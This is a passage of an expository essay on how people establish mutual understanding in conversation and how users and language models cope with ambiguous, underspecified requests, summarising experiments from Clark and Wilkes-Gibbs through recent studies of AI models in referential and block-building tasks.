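So far, the listener has had to interpret a finished message alone. In conversation, the speaker and listener can check that they understand each other as they go. Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991) discusses a recorded exchange in which a man they call Alan asks a woman, Barbara, whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". In their view, Alan had spoken the words of the question but hadn't succeeded in asking it until Barbara understood it.

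People establish that they have understood each other through a process called *grounding*. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something, and in the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it. Since nobody can understand anyone perfectly, people aim for understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The standard for a telephone number is high, because one wrong digit makes it useless. In a study of calls to British directory enquiries, callers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. Two people can also apply different standards to the same conversation. For example, a father may keep testing whether his five-year-old son understands how to work a machine after the boy is sure that he does.

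Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence that they have been understood, and don't just rely on an absence of complaints. The most common forms are acknowledgements such as "uh huh", a relevant next remark, and continued attention. A next remark can be especially informative because it shows how the listener took the previous one. When Groucho Marx says "I want you to meet Mr. Jones" and Chico asks where he should meet him, Groucho can tell how Chico has misunderstood. If Chico had only nodded, the misunderstanding would have lasted longer. Similarly, the manager would learn almost nothing about how a system had read her request if it replied "I'll clean up the spreadsheet", but she could correct a misreading if it replied "I'll remove the duplicate rows".

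How easily people can exchange such evidence depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan compare seven media by eight features, and four of the media show the range:

| Medium | What it gives the two people |
|---|---|
| Face to face | The same surroundings; sight and sound of each other; immediate delivery; both can send at once; turns stay in order |
| Telephone | Sound of each other; immediate delivery; both can send at once; turns stay in order |
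| Typed conversation on linked screens | Immediate delivery; turns stay in order; earlier messages stay visible for a while |
| E-mail | A text that the reader can go back to and the writer can revise before sending |

They also list eleven costs of grounding. The speaker bears the costs of planning and producing a message, the listener bears those of receiving and understanding it, and both bear the rest, which include the costs of delays, of changing speakers, and of making and repairing mistakes. Reducing one cost often raises another. A long pause to find the right words is awkward on the telephone but goes unnoticed in an e-mail. A short question from the listener is little trouble on the telephone but much more by e-mail, where the answer may arrive after many other messages. E-mail writers therefore have a reason to put more effort into the first message. Someone who gives a system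 a written request and leaves it to work alone is closer to the e-mail writer than to the caller, even if the request appears in a chat window.

### The ice skater

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied how pairs of people build common ground when they start with almost none. Eight pairs of Stanford students sat with a screen between partners. Both partners had the same 12 cards, each showing an abstract black figure made from the pieces of a tangram puzzle. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange theirs the same way. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times with the same figures in new orders, and the pairs misplaced only 2% of the cards overall.

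In the first round, one director described a figure as a person "who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". The description became "the person ice skating that has two arms?" in the second round and "the ice skater" by the sixth. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their average turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about 1.

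The shrinking number of cards within each round could have explained part of this, because a short description is enough when few cards are left. In the first round, directors did use about 4.6 fewer words with each successive position. But by the sixth round the decline was only 0.4 words per position, although the number of remaining cards fell just as fast. By then the pairs were relying on descriptions they had already agreed on.

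The matchers helped to produce these descriptions. In one case, a director described a figure as a person carrying something like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked, "The guy that's pointing to the left again?" The director accepted this and used it in the next round. Another pair never settled on a common view of one figure, and spoke of "your monk" and "my machine-gun". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite earlier experiments by Krauss and Weinheimer, in which people shortened their descriptions only if the listener could speak in return. Repetition alone was not enough. (In 2026, researchers repeated the matching task with AI models as partners.)

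Eight pairs of students is a small sample, and most requests are about things that already have names, but people also make agreements about ordinary objects. Brennan and Clark (1996), in *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation*, found that speakers who had called a shoe "the loafer" to distinguish it from other shoes often kept calling it that when it was the only shoe left, though "the shoe" would have been clear and shorter. They call this a *conceptual pact*, a temporary agreement on how to think of an object as well as what to call it. A newcomer who hears "the ice skater" knows both words but can't tell which of the 12 figures they refer to. Office phrases such as "the usual clean-up" can be unclear to a newcomer in the same way.

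Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain these results by a principle of *least collaborative effort*: people try to minimise the work they do together, not just their own. Directors sometimes began with a description they knew to be inadequate, because they were short of time or didn't know what the matcher would accept. The question mark in "that has two arms?" marks a rising tone, which the director used to ask whether the description was adequate. An incomplete request is therefore not always careless, because the speaker may reasonably expect a quick question from the listener to take less effort than working out a perfect message in advance, though this fails if the listener doesn't ask.

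### Repair

*Repair* means noticing and correcting a misunderstanding during a conversation. Speakers prefer to correct themselves, as in "this year, I mean this quarter", and usually do so as soon as they notice the problem. This saves effort, because a correction the listener starts takes at least one extra turn.

When listeners do start a repair, their question often shows what they missed. Clark and Krych (2004) distinguish between failing to notice that someone has spoken, which calls for "What?" or "Pardon?", and failing to catch a particular word. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs use the example "the dog that just barked". A listener who missed the last word can ask "The dog that just what?", and one who heard everything but can see several dogs can ask "Which one?" The speaker can tell from these more specific questions which part to fix.

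In the tangram task, repair was common at first and then nearly disappeared. Matchers asked for more description on 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the sixth. They suggested additions, such as "kind of standing up?", on 37% of placements in the first round and 2% in the sixth. They rejected the director's description and offered a different one on 10% of placements in the first round and none in the last.

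Listeners in ordinary conversation also often have to check what a speaker said or meant. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse et al., 2015) examined informal talk in 12 languages and found that listeners did this about once every 1.4 minutes on average. In all 12 languages, they had three ways of doing it: an open request such as "Huh?", a question about one part of what was said, such as "Who?", and a guess for the speaker to confirm, such as "You mean Joe?" They tended to choose the most specific one they could.

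These counts include only problems that somebody noticed. A listener who misunderstands without realising it will carry on, and the speaker will take this as a sign of understanding. Speakers also tend to overestimate how well others understand them, so they may not look for further evidence.

### Whose point of view comes first

The psychologist Boaz Keysar proposes that listeners first interpret a remark from their own point of view and use what they know about the speaker to correct the result (Keysar 1998, in *Language Users as Problem Solvers*). The initial interpretation is quick and nearly automatic. The correction is slower and takes effort, so it sometimes comes too late, although the two processes may overlap in time. Keysar disputes the impression, which theories of common ground can give, that listeners consider only what they share with the speaker.

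For example, Mary comes to John's house to pick up his daughter and asks, "Is she ready?" John's wife is also getting ready to go out, but Mary doesn't know that, so she must mean the daughter. Keysar's model predicts that John may still briefly consider his wife. In an experiment based on this situation, listeners were slower and made more errors when something only they knew suggested a second possible meaning for a pronoun.

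Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, tested the idea with real objects. A participant and a director sat on opposite sides of a set of 16 pigeonholes, some with backs that blocked the director's view. The participant might see three candles, for instance, while the director saw only the two larger ones. The director, who was secretly working for the researchers, then asked the participant to move "the small candle". This had to mean the smaller of the two candles they could both see, since the director didn't know about the third.

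Cameras tracked the participants' eyes. On average, participants looked at the hidden object more than half a second before they looked at the right one. They reached for the hidden object in 23% of these trials, and usually picked it up and moved it. Keysar and colleagues then repeated the experiment with participants who had hidden the objects themselves, and so knew what the director couldn't see. They still reached for the wrong object 20% of the time.

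A system that can search a whole company drive is in a similar position to these participants. When the manager writes "the customer spreadsheet", the system may find a second spreadsheet that she has never seen but that seems to fit her words better.

Critics replied that the test was biased against the listeners, because the hidden candle was the smallest of the three and so fitted "the small candle" better than the one the director meant. Other eye-tracking studies, with simpler displays, found that listeners took the speaker's point of view into account from the earliest moments.

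*The Division of Labor in Communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2021) makes a different criticism, drawing on Clark's idea of shared effort. Considering someone else's point of view takes effort, so how much effort a listener makes should depend on how much the speaker can be expected to make. A speaker who can see that some of the pigeonholes are closed to them would normally take care to be specific, but Keysar's directors read from a script and didn't.

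In their first experiment, Hawkins and colleagues found that speakers used an average of 1.3 more words when they knew their partner could see objects that they couldn't, adding colours and patterns they would otherwise have left out. The second experiment closely copied a later study by Keysar, with 116 pairs of people communicating by text. Listeners moved the hidden object in 51% of the critical trials when speakers sent the original scripted wording, compared with 20% when speakers chose their own words. Listeners with scripted speakers also made fewer errors as the game went on, apparently because they learned to expect less help.

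These results explain many of the errors, but not all. Even when directors were free to be as clear as they liked, listeners made errors in a fifth of the critical trials, mostly on three of the eight sets of objects.

More recent evidence fits neither side well. *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension* (Barr, Sirniö and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a speaker's information is out of date. (Barr had also worked on Keysar's experiments.) The speaker looked at a screen of five pictures, planned an instruction such as "click on the large bone", and turned away. One picture then changed while only the listener was watching.

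The researchers measured how soon listeners could tell which picture the speaker meant. If a large bone and a small bone are the only pair of pictures that differ just in size, the word "large" is enough to identify the large bone. If there are also a large and a small envelope, the listener has to wait for the word "bone". By changing one picture, the researchers could show the listener one such pair and the speaker two, or the reverse.

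If listeners started from their own point of view, they should have been fast whenever they saw a single pair themselves, and if they adopted the speaker's, whenever the speaker had seen a single pair. In the second experiment, they were fast only when both people had seen a single pair, taking 963 milliseconds on average to choose. They took 1,034 milliseconds when both had seen two pairs, and longer still, 1,075 or 1,088 milliseconds, when the numbers differed. A theory in which listeners blend the two points of view would predict that times for differing numbers fall between the other two.

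Barr and colleagues suggest that listeners who notice a conflict either stop drawing early conclusions from the speaker's choice of words or have trouble keeping both points of view in mind. In this task, the conflict slowed listeners by only about a twentieth of a second, and they chose the right picture in 99.9% of the critical trials. But these listeners had watched the picture change, so they knew exactly how the speaker's information differed from their own.

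## Why speakers do not notice what they left out

Unlike Barr's listeners, a manager who writes a request gets no warning that the other person's information differs from her own. If she knows an outside agency is coming on Friday, "Clean up the customer spreadsheet" looks to her like an instruction to strip out the phone numbers. It will look the same when she rereads the message before sending it, because she still knows about the agency.

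Psychologists have two names for this kind of error. The *curse of knowledge* makes it hard for people who know something to reason from the point of view of someone who doesn't. The *illusion of transparency* leads speakers to overestimate how visible their thoughts and intentions are to others. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) credits the first idea to Camerer and colleagues (1989) and the second to Gilovich and colleagues (1998), and treats both as ways of overestimating common ground. The two are hard to separate in practice, but the manager would show the curse of knowledge if she forgot that her listener hasn't heard about the agency, and the illusion of transparency if she assumed that her words conveyed her worry about phone numbers.

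In an unpublished study from 1990 that psychologists often cite, Newton gave people a list of 25 familiar songs. Some chose a song and tapped out its rhythm, and the others tried to name it. The listeners rarely could, but the tappers greatly overestimated how many songs the listeners would name. A tapper can hardly avoid hearing the tune in their head while tapping, but the listener hears only the taps.

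### The restaurant message

Written words can mislead in the same way. In a 1994 experiment by Keysar, people read a story where June recommends a restaurant to Mark, who eats there and leaves her a message calling the dinner "marvelous, just marvelous". When the story said that Mark had eaten badly, 59% of readers took the message as sarcastic and expected June to notice. When he had eaten well, only 3% expected her to hear any sarcasm. June got the same message both times and didn't know how the meal had been. In a later version of the experiment, Mark ate badly but wanted to hide it, and readers then expected June to believe him. They seem to have assumed that she would understand whatever Mark wanted her to.

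Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, retold these experiments in a 2007 essay, *Illusion of Transparency*. One commenter objected that readers could reasonably assume Mark had used a tone of voice June would recognise. According to a reply, people gave the same answers when Mark left a written note. The essay also describes an experiment by Keysar and Bly that avoids this problem because it doesn't involve two friends. They told some people that the old idiom "the goose hangs high" means the future looks good, and told others that it means the future looks gloomy. Each group thought a listener who had never heard the idiom would be more likely to guess the meaning the group had learned.

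The essay is about human conversation and doesn't discuss AI. In December 2007, Yudkowsky linked to it from *Fake Utility Functions*, an essay about people who believe they have found one simple goal that would make a superintelligent AI turn out well. People who propose such goals could easily make the same error. Someone who suggests "make people happy" knows what they would and wouldn't count as happiness, so they may not notice how little of this those three words convey.

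### How often speakers think they got through

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, tested how well speakers judge whether they have been understood. They gave 40 pairs of people 16 ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", in which either Angela or the man could have the gun. The speaker tried to convey one particular meaning by saying the sentence aloud, then judged whether the listener had understood it. Speakers thought they had succeeded 72% of the time, but listeners understood the intended meaning only 61% of the time.

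The gap of 11 percentage points makes speakers look more accurate than they were, because some of their errors cancelled out. When listeners misunderstood, speakers thought they had understood in 46% of cases. When listeners understood, speakers thought they hadn't in 12%. Multiplying these rates by 39% and 61% gives the share of all attempts that ended each way:

| | Speaker thought the listener understood | Speaker thought the listener misunderstood |
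|---|---|---|
| Listener understood | 54% | 7% |
| Listener misunderstood | 18% | 21% |

Speakers therefore missed 46% of the misunderstandings. Two accounts from the university, Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information* and an article in the student newspaper, the Chicago Maroon, reverse this figure. They report that listeners misunderstood in nearly half of the cases where speakers thought they had succeeded. The table puts that share at 18 out of 72, or a quarter.

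Most of the speakers overestimated their success even though they knew in advance that the sentences were ambiguous. Speakers get no such warning in ordinary life.

### Why knowing the meaning is only part of the cause

Keysar and Henly also played recordings of the speakers to 37 other people, after telling them which meaning each speaker was trying to convey. These overhearers expected listeners to understand 56% of the time, slightly below the actual rate. They knew the intended meanings, as the speakers did, but did not overestimate the speakers' success. This suggests that the curse of knowledge was not the whole cause of the speakers' overconfidence.

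Keysar offers two explanations for the difference. Speaking takes mental effort, which may leave the speaker less able to judge the result. Speakers also know which pauses and stresses they used to make the meaning clear, and may overestimate how much these helped. A speaker who means that the man has the gun may think they paused clearly after "Angela shot", when the listener heard no pause. In support of the second explanation, speakers overestimated themselves less on sentences such as "The typist tried to read the letter without her glasses", where intonation cannot show whether "letter" means a piece of mail or a letter of the alphabet.

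Knowledge alone can still mislead people. The readers of Mark's story hadn't written his message, but knowing about the meal was enough to change what they expected June to hear in it.

Someone typing a request can't use intonation, but may imagine it anyway. In *Egocentrism over e-mail*, Kruger and colleagues (2005) ran five experiments and found that people tend to overestimate how well they can convey tone and emotion by e-mail. A writer who intends sarcasm "hears" it in the text. Recipients also overestimated how well they had understood. The curse of knowledge is a poor explanation for their error, because they didn't know what the writer meant.

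### Listeners who are sure they understood

If listeners could tell when they had misunderstood, they could ask, and the speaker's overconfidence would do less harm. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau and colleagues (2022) tested whether listeners can tell, using 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers seated back to back. Each speaker said 12 ambiguous phrases, each time trying to convey one of four listed meanings. "What have you been up to?", for example, could show plain interest, anger that someone was half an hour late, suspicion of an affair or suspicion of a planned surprise. The researchers later played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese but had the phrases and meanings in English. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

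| Listeners | Were right | Thought they were right | Speakers thought they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin speakers | 44% | 85% | 70% |
| Americans who knew no Chinese | 35% | 65% | 50% |

Speakers would have learned little from a listener's assurance that everything was clear, because listeners were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Among the Mandarin-speaking pairs, the speaker and the listener both believed the message had got through 61% of the time, and in 48% of those cases it hadn't.

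The gap is probably narrower than 41 percentage points in ordinary requests. The researchers chose the meanings at random, so listeners couldn't use the situation to rule any of them out, whereas a person who arrives late usually knows what "What have you been up to?" means. People also tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks, partly because a listener who is right 44% of the time has more room to guess too high than too low. On the other hand, Lau and colleagues point out that telling everyone the phrases were ambiguous gave them a better chance of avoiding the illusion than they would have had in normal conversation.

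### Friends and spouses

Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2011) found in *The closeness-communication bias* that people can judge a friend's perspective less accurately than a stranger's. Their first experiment used a grid of objects like the one in Keysar's candle study, with some slots hidden from the person giving directions (the director). For example, the director might say "Move the mouse" when both people could see a computer mouse but only the listener could see a toy mouse in a hidden slot. The director was either a friend of the listener or a stranger. Listeners moved the hidden object on 24% of trials with a friend and 15% with a stranger.

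Listeners were about as likely to look at the hidden object with a friend (63%) as with a stranger (65%), but they corrected themselves more slowly with a friend. Savitsky and colleagues conclude that people keep track of a stranger's point of view because they know it may differ from their own, and "let down their guard" with a friend because they presume the friend's is similar. The criticism by Hawkins and colleagues applies here too, because the directors were reading scripted instructions. Listeners may have made less effort with friends because they expected friends to choose clearer words.

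Two further experiments tested speakers with ambiguous phrases that had four possible meanings. In one, 24 couples, married for an average of 14.4 years, took part two couples at a time. Speakers expected their spouses to understand them considerably better than strangers would, but both groups did about equally well. In the other, 60 students took part with a close friend. Friends did slightly better than strangers, but by much less than the speakers expected.

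A long relationship must help with many real messages, since spouses can draw on years of shared history that they could not use with these phrases. Savitsky and colleagues similarly say that a chef and a sous-chef may understand each other's smallest gestures in the kitchen, but they expect trouble when people assume that an understanding built in one area will carry over to another. A manager whose assistant has formatted her reports correctly for months could make this mistake when she first asks it to handle customer records.

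### When the listener can answer back

In the experiments with ambiguous phrases, listeners couldn't ask questions and speakers couldn't try again, so they lacked the feedback that people normally use to build common ground. Lau and colleagues therefore think their results apply directly to e-mails, notes and voicemails, but only tentatively to conversation.

Feedback doesn't remove the problem entirely. Lau and colleagues describe a study of hospital interns who briefed their replacements at the end of a shift. For 60% of patients, the replacement didn't identify the piece of information the departing intern considered most important, yet the interns rated these handovers highly. Feedback can itself be ambiguous. In another of their examples, a travel agent asked a customer for his first initial and last name. He said "Y", and she answered, "Because we need it for the reservation." He realised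 that she had heard "why", explained that Y was his initial and spelled out his surname, Bassok. She took the last two letters for "OK" and sent him a ticket for Y. Bass.

### Do users relax with a fluent AI system?

An AI system that writes like an articulate colleague might lead its users to take less care in explaining themselves, as people do with friends. If so, users would tell a system less as it got better at conversation. Studies of users have so far tested this hypothesis only indirectly.

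In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026) had Italians who knew neither Spanish nor Chinese listen to ambiguous sentences in one of the two. Given a translation of each sentence, they chose among four possible intentions. With Spanish, they were right 40% of the time but thought they were right 80% of the time. With a Chinese dialect, they were right 26% of the time but thought they were right 54% of the time. Both accuracy and confidence were higher with the more familiar language, but confidence rose more. A fluent reply from an AI system may feel familiar in a similar way and lead users to overestimate how well it understood them, although these participants were judging their own understanding, not someone else's.

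Some researchers believe that users expect too much of AI. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) argues that because AI assistants appear fluent and good at reasoning, users often assume that a model can work out missing goals or resolve ambiguity on its own. In *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human* (2026), Diefenbach and Ullrich argue that the resemblance to human conversation activates misleading ideas about AI. Neither claim includes a measurement of how much users leave out as a result.

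There is also evidence that some users do the opposite. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) compares how people specify long projects for an AI system and for a human colleague. Participants felt that the AI needed highly detailed, prescriptive instructions, while they gave the colleague broad goals and trusted them to interpret these. One participant described success for a human collaborator as the teams feeling "confident, excited, and energized". These participants may have known more about AI than most users, since one of the projects was a new interface for large models.

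Other users fall between these extremes. In interviews with 20 users of Microsoft's Copilot, *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) found that almost all had worked out a strategy for writing prompts, but no strategy was dominant and many conflicted. Some wrote as much detail as possible because they believed they would get a more detailed answer. Others split a task into several short prompts because they thought the system missed details in long ones. Some asked Copilot as they would ask a person because they believed it responds like one. The hypothesis would most obviously apply to this last group.

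*Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of fluency, though only in speech. Participants took turns with a recorded voice to describe and pick out objects on a grid. The voice was fluent for 30 of them, and for the other 26 it began its descriptions with "uh" or "um". The researchers expected people to think harder about what a hesitant partner could see. They counted how often participants said "small" when only they could see the larger object, so their partner didn't need the word. Participants did this slightly more with the hesitant voice, contrary to the prediction, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish a difference. People who played with the fluent voice also rated it as less competent after the game than before, so its fluency hadn't led them to trust it much. The voice was pre-recorded and named drawings, which makes it a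 limited substitute for a system that can discuss a user's work.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment on what users do after a system appears to have understood them. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. An assistant gave each person one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement, such as a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences.

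Participants who answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They accepted 60% of answers unchanged, compared with 46%, and accepted 52% of the faulty answers, compared with 39%. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so the difference seems to have come from the exchange itself.

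Part of the difference may have been justified. The assistant tailored its answers to one group's stated preferences, while the other group got options chosen at random, some of which they presumably disliked. This would explain why acceptance of sound answers rose by about as much as acceptance of faulty ones. Participants who had answered questions pointed out the planted fault less often (in 30% of faulty answers, compared with 38%), but this difference could be due to chance. Everyone sent the same prewritten request, so the experiment can't show whether people who feel understood write less.

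Users may also put up with misunderstandings they have noticed. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites the finding that people are less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believe their partner is an AI. The finding comes from *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents* (Corti and Gillespie, 2016), a study in which people talked to Cleverbot, a chatbot that predates today's language models. Some participants typed to it on a screen, and others talked to a person who repeated its replies aloud from an earpiece. In each setting, the researchers told some participants that the words came from a chatbot. People attempted fewer repairs when they knew they were talking to a chatbot, and also when they used the screen.

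This resembles the way people relax with friends, but people may skip corrections with a friend because they assume the friend has understood, and with Cleverbot because they doubt it ever will. If low expectations are the cause, users should correct today's far more capable systems more often than they corrected Cleverbot, unless they trust those systems so much that they no longer look for misunderstandings.

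## How language models fill the gaps

When the manager's request reaches a chat system, the language model receives one long text. The developer's standing instructions usually come first, followed by the conversation so far, including the model's own replies, and then her message. The system may add the spreadsheet or search results. If neither she nor the system has included information about the outside agency, the model can only rely on what it learned in training.

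Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, describe the outcome as a sum over the things a user might intend. If C is the text the model has received, I a possible intention and R a response, then

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

P(I | C) depends on how the model interprets the request, and P(R | I) depends on how well it carries out the task it chooses. Suppose a model interprets the request as D, stripping out personal data, with probability 0.1, and does any of the four tasks properly 95% of the time. A manager who wants D then gets it with probability 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.5%. Perfect execution of all four tasks would raise this only to 10%.

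The formula describes only a model's outward behaviour, and the model need not go through a list of intentions one by one. The formula also assumes that the rest of the conversation makes no difference once the intention is fixed.

### Typical readings and rated answers

A language model first learns to predict text by many writers, which gives it a prior over what people tend to mean. Liu and colleagues argue that a model short of information falls back on the reading that suits an "average user". The perfect reasoner in the example of the hundred managers did the same when it chose A every time. A larger model may also detect a clue in the file that a smaller one would miss, so Liu and colleagues go too far when they add that a larger model only fits this average more closely.

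Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. An early experiment suggests that this helps models work out what a user wants. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2023), Tamkin, Handa and colleagues gave people and models sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", each labeled X or Y. The label might depend on whether the sentence mentioned an animal or on whether it mentioned an outdoor place, and one example wasn't enough to tell which. As the number of examples grew from none to twenty, the best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, identified the rule more accurately than people did. It had about 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and had been trained on human feedback. Models with only that size or only that training did much worse.

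Every model still fell well short of an ideal reasoner, which guessed at random until the examples settled the rule and then made no mistakes. When the instruction withheld the category and there were only two examples, people and the better models scored about 50%, as expected if they had no reason to favour either rule. People did better on one task, in which the label depended on whether the sentence contained a negation, such as "may not". They got every answer right without being told the rule, apparently because a negation stands out to them. The models had no such bias. A default that works well between two people can therefore fail between a person and a model, even when both have read the same words.

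Training on ratings may also teach a model to answer when it should ask. Suppose a rater sees a single reply to the manager's request and gives it 1 point for the task the manager wanted, 0 for any other task and 0.4 for a sensible question, since the spreadsheet is still untouched. Over the hundred managers, doing A earns 0.6 points on average and asking earns 0.4, so training will favour doing A. A rater who waited for the end of the conversation might give 0.9 to a question followed by the right task, and training would then favour asking. (The scores are made up, but the difference between rating one reply and rating the whole exchange is real.)

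Liu and colleagues make a version of this argument, calling early assumptions a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasive replies. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) also blame training that rewards the next reply, citing earlier work. Neither group tested the claim by training otherwise identical models on different kinds of rating.

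### Two speakers who leave things out

Language models can fill in many of the details that speakers leave out. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on building structures from coloured blocks, using written instructions that sometimes omitted a colour or a number. One instruction asks for a stack of three green blocks and then for "a yellow stack" next to it, without giving the yellow stack's height. People tend to assume that it matches the green one.

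The instructions came from two invented speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Each gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out a detail. Pia's missing details always matched the earlier structure, while Lisa's didn't match it in 8 of the 12 cases. After each attempt, the model learned what the speaker had wanted, so it could work out which speaker's missing details it could safely assume matched.

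GPT-5.1 made the expected assumption with Pia 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%, although nobody had told them how to treat a missing detail. In one version of the test, the models also rated their confidence from 1 to 4. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, Gemini's 0.28 and Claude's 0.1. On complete instructions, the speaker made no difference to the ratings. So at least two of the models recognized that the problem was Lisa's omissions, not her instructions in general.

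In the other version, the models could ask one question before building. They gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. Filling a gap without asking earns 20p − 10 points on average, where p is the probability of being right. Asking and then building correctly earns 5, so asking is better whenever p is below 0.75. p is 1 for Pia's omissions and one in three for Lisa's. A flawless builder who knew this from the start would ask only Lisa and score 340 points. Asking both speakers about every gap would score 280, and never asking would score 240.

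| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to the best strategy. GPT-5.1 almost never asked, even though its confidence ratings had distinguished most sharply between the speakers. Gemini and Claude asked about the right instructions but treated both speakers nearly alike. When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the speakers, the models wrongly said that Lisa left out information more often. Both speakers left out the same amount, and only the reliability of the usual assumption differed.

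In an earlier study, people doing the same building task asked questions on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's, even though nobody answered. The comparison with the models is loose because these figures cover only the half of the participants who asked any questions, and they lost no points for asking. The models' figures also come from only four lists of instructions. In a trial run with no penalty for questions, the models had asked about almost every gap, so a small penalty can change how often a model asks without teaching it whom to ask.

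An assistant with this habit would serve some people in an office better than others. If one manager always means the same thing by "clean up" and another means something different each time, the assistant would either guess for both or question both, regardless of what it could have learned from their past corrections.

### Twelve baskets

The tangram task of Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs is a harder test, because the partners have to find names for things that have none. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated it with photographs of baskets. (LVLMs are large vision-language models.) The director saw 12 baskets in a set order and described them in a text chat. The matcher saw the same 12 plus four others, and tried to pick out the director's 12 and put them in the same order. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets,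 in a different order each time.

The 89 pairs covered every combination of people and GPT-5.2:

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Change in accuracy per round | Change in words per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 32 | +4.0 points | −75 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | −5.3 points | +11 |
| GPT-5.2 | Human | 17 | −15.3 points | −25 |
| Human | GPT-5.2 | 22 | −1.1 points | −129 |

The last row's change in accuracy could be due to chance, and so could every change in words except that of the human pairs.

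Human pairs started at 80% accuracy and passed 90% by the fourth round, while using fewer and fewer words. One pair settled on calling a basket the "scary rodent". Pairs of models started at about 90% but used roughly three times as many words as human pairs and never shortened their descriptions. Model matchers typically repeated the director's whole description, where a person would have typed "got it".

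When GPT-5.2 directed a human matcher, accuracy began at 85% and fell by 15 points a round. The model kept adding new words to its descriptions of baskets that the pair had already matched, so the matcher couldn't rely on what had worked before. From the second round on, it also sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. A matcher who understood every word would still lose points for that, so the fall in accuracy overstates how badly the partners understood each other. Pairs with a human director and a model matcher had the lowest accuracy in the first round and didn't improve, although they exchanged the most words.

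The researchers had set GPT-5.2's reasoning to "none" so that it would reply at conversational speed, though its prompt did ask for some written reasoning before each message. They later ran pairs of models with reasoning switched on:

| Reasoning setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (main experiment) | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| Low | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
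| Medium | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| High | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% |

Because accuracy didn't rise steadily, Zeng and colleagues conclude that reasoning produced no common ground. But a pair that starts with 11 or 12 baskets right has almost no room to improve, and none of the pairs with reasoning ended as low as those without. The models' long, repetitive descriptions are better evidence for the conclusion, since they persisted in the follow-up runs. Each setting had at most two runs, and one basket changes the accuracy of a single run by 8.3 points, so small differences in the table mean little. None of the follow-up runs included a person, so they don't show whether reasoning would have prevented the collapse with human matchers.

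Two other changes, simplifying the prompt and pairing different models, didn't help. With the simpler prompt, pairs of GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 75% over the four rounds. In the mixed pairs, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro ended at 50% whichever of them directed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ended at 8% when GPT-5.2 directed and 63% when Claude did.

Pairs of models did better in another experiment. As Zeng and colleagues summarise it, Jones and colleagues (2026) had partners take turns describing tangram figures for 50 rounds and told both of them after each choice whether it was right. Pairs of models became more accurate and more consistent in their wording, as pairs of people did. Pairs made up of a person and a model did poorly, even when the researchers prompted the model to write more concisely, as a person would. The feedback may explain part of the difference between the two experiments,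 because the basket players had to find out for themselves whether they had understood each other.

Models also have trouble when a partner sees a scene from another side, which makes "left" ambiguous. Tang and colleagues (2024) studied this using nearly 3,000 descriptions that people had written for partners with a different viewpoint. Models did worse than people at both describing and finding objects. One model improved after training on evidence of which descriptions had succeeded, but it still did worse than people.

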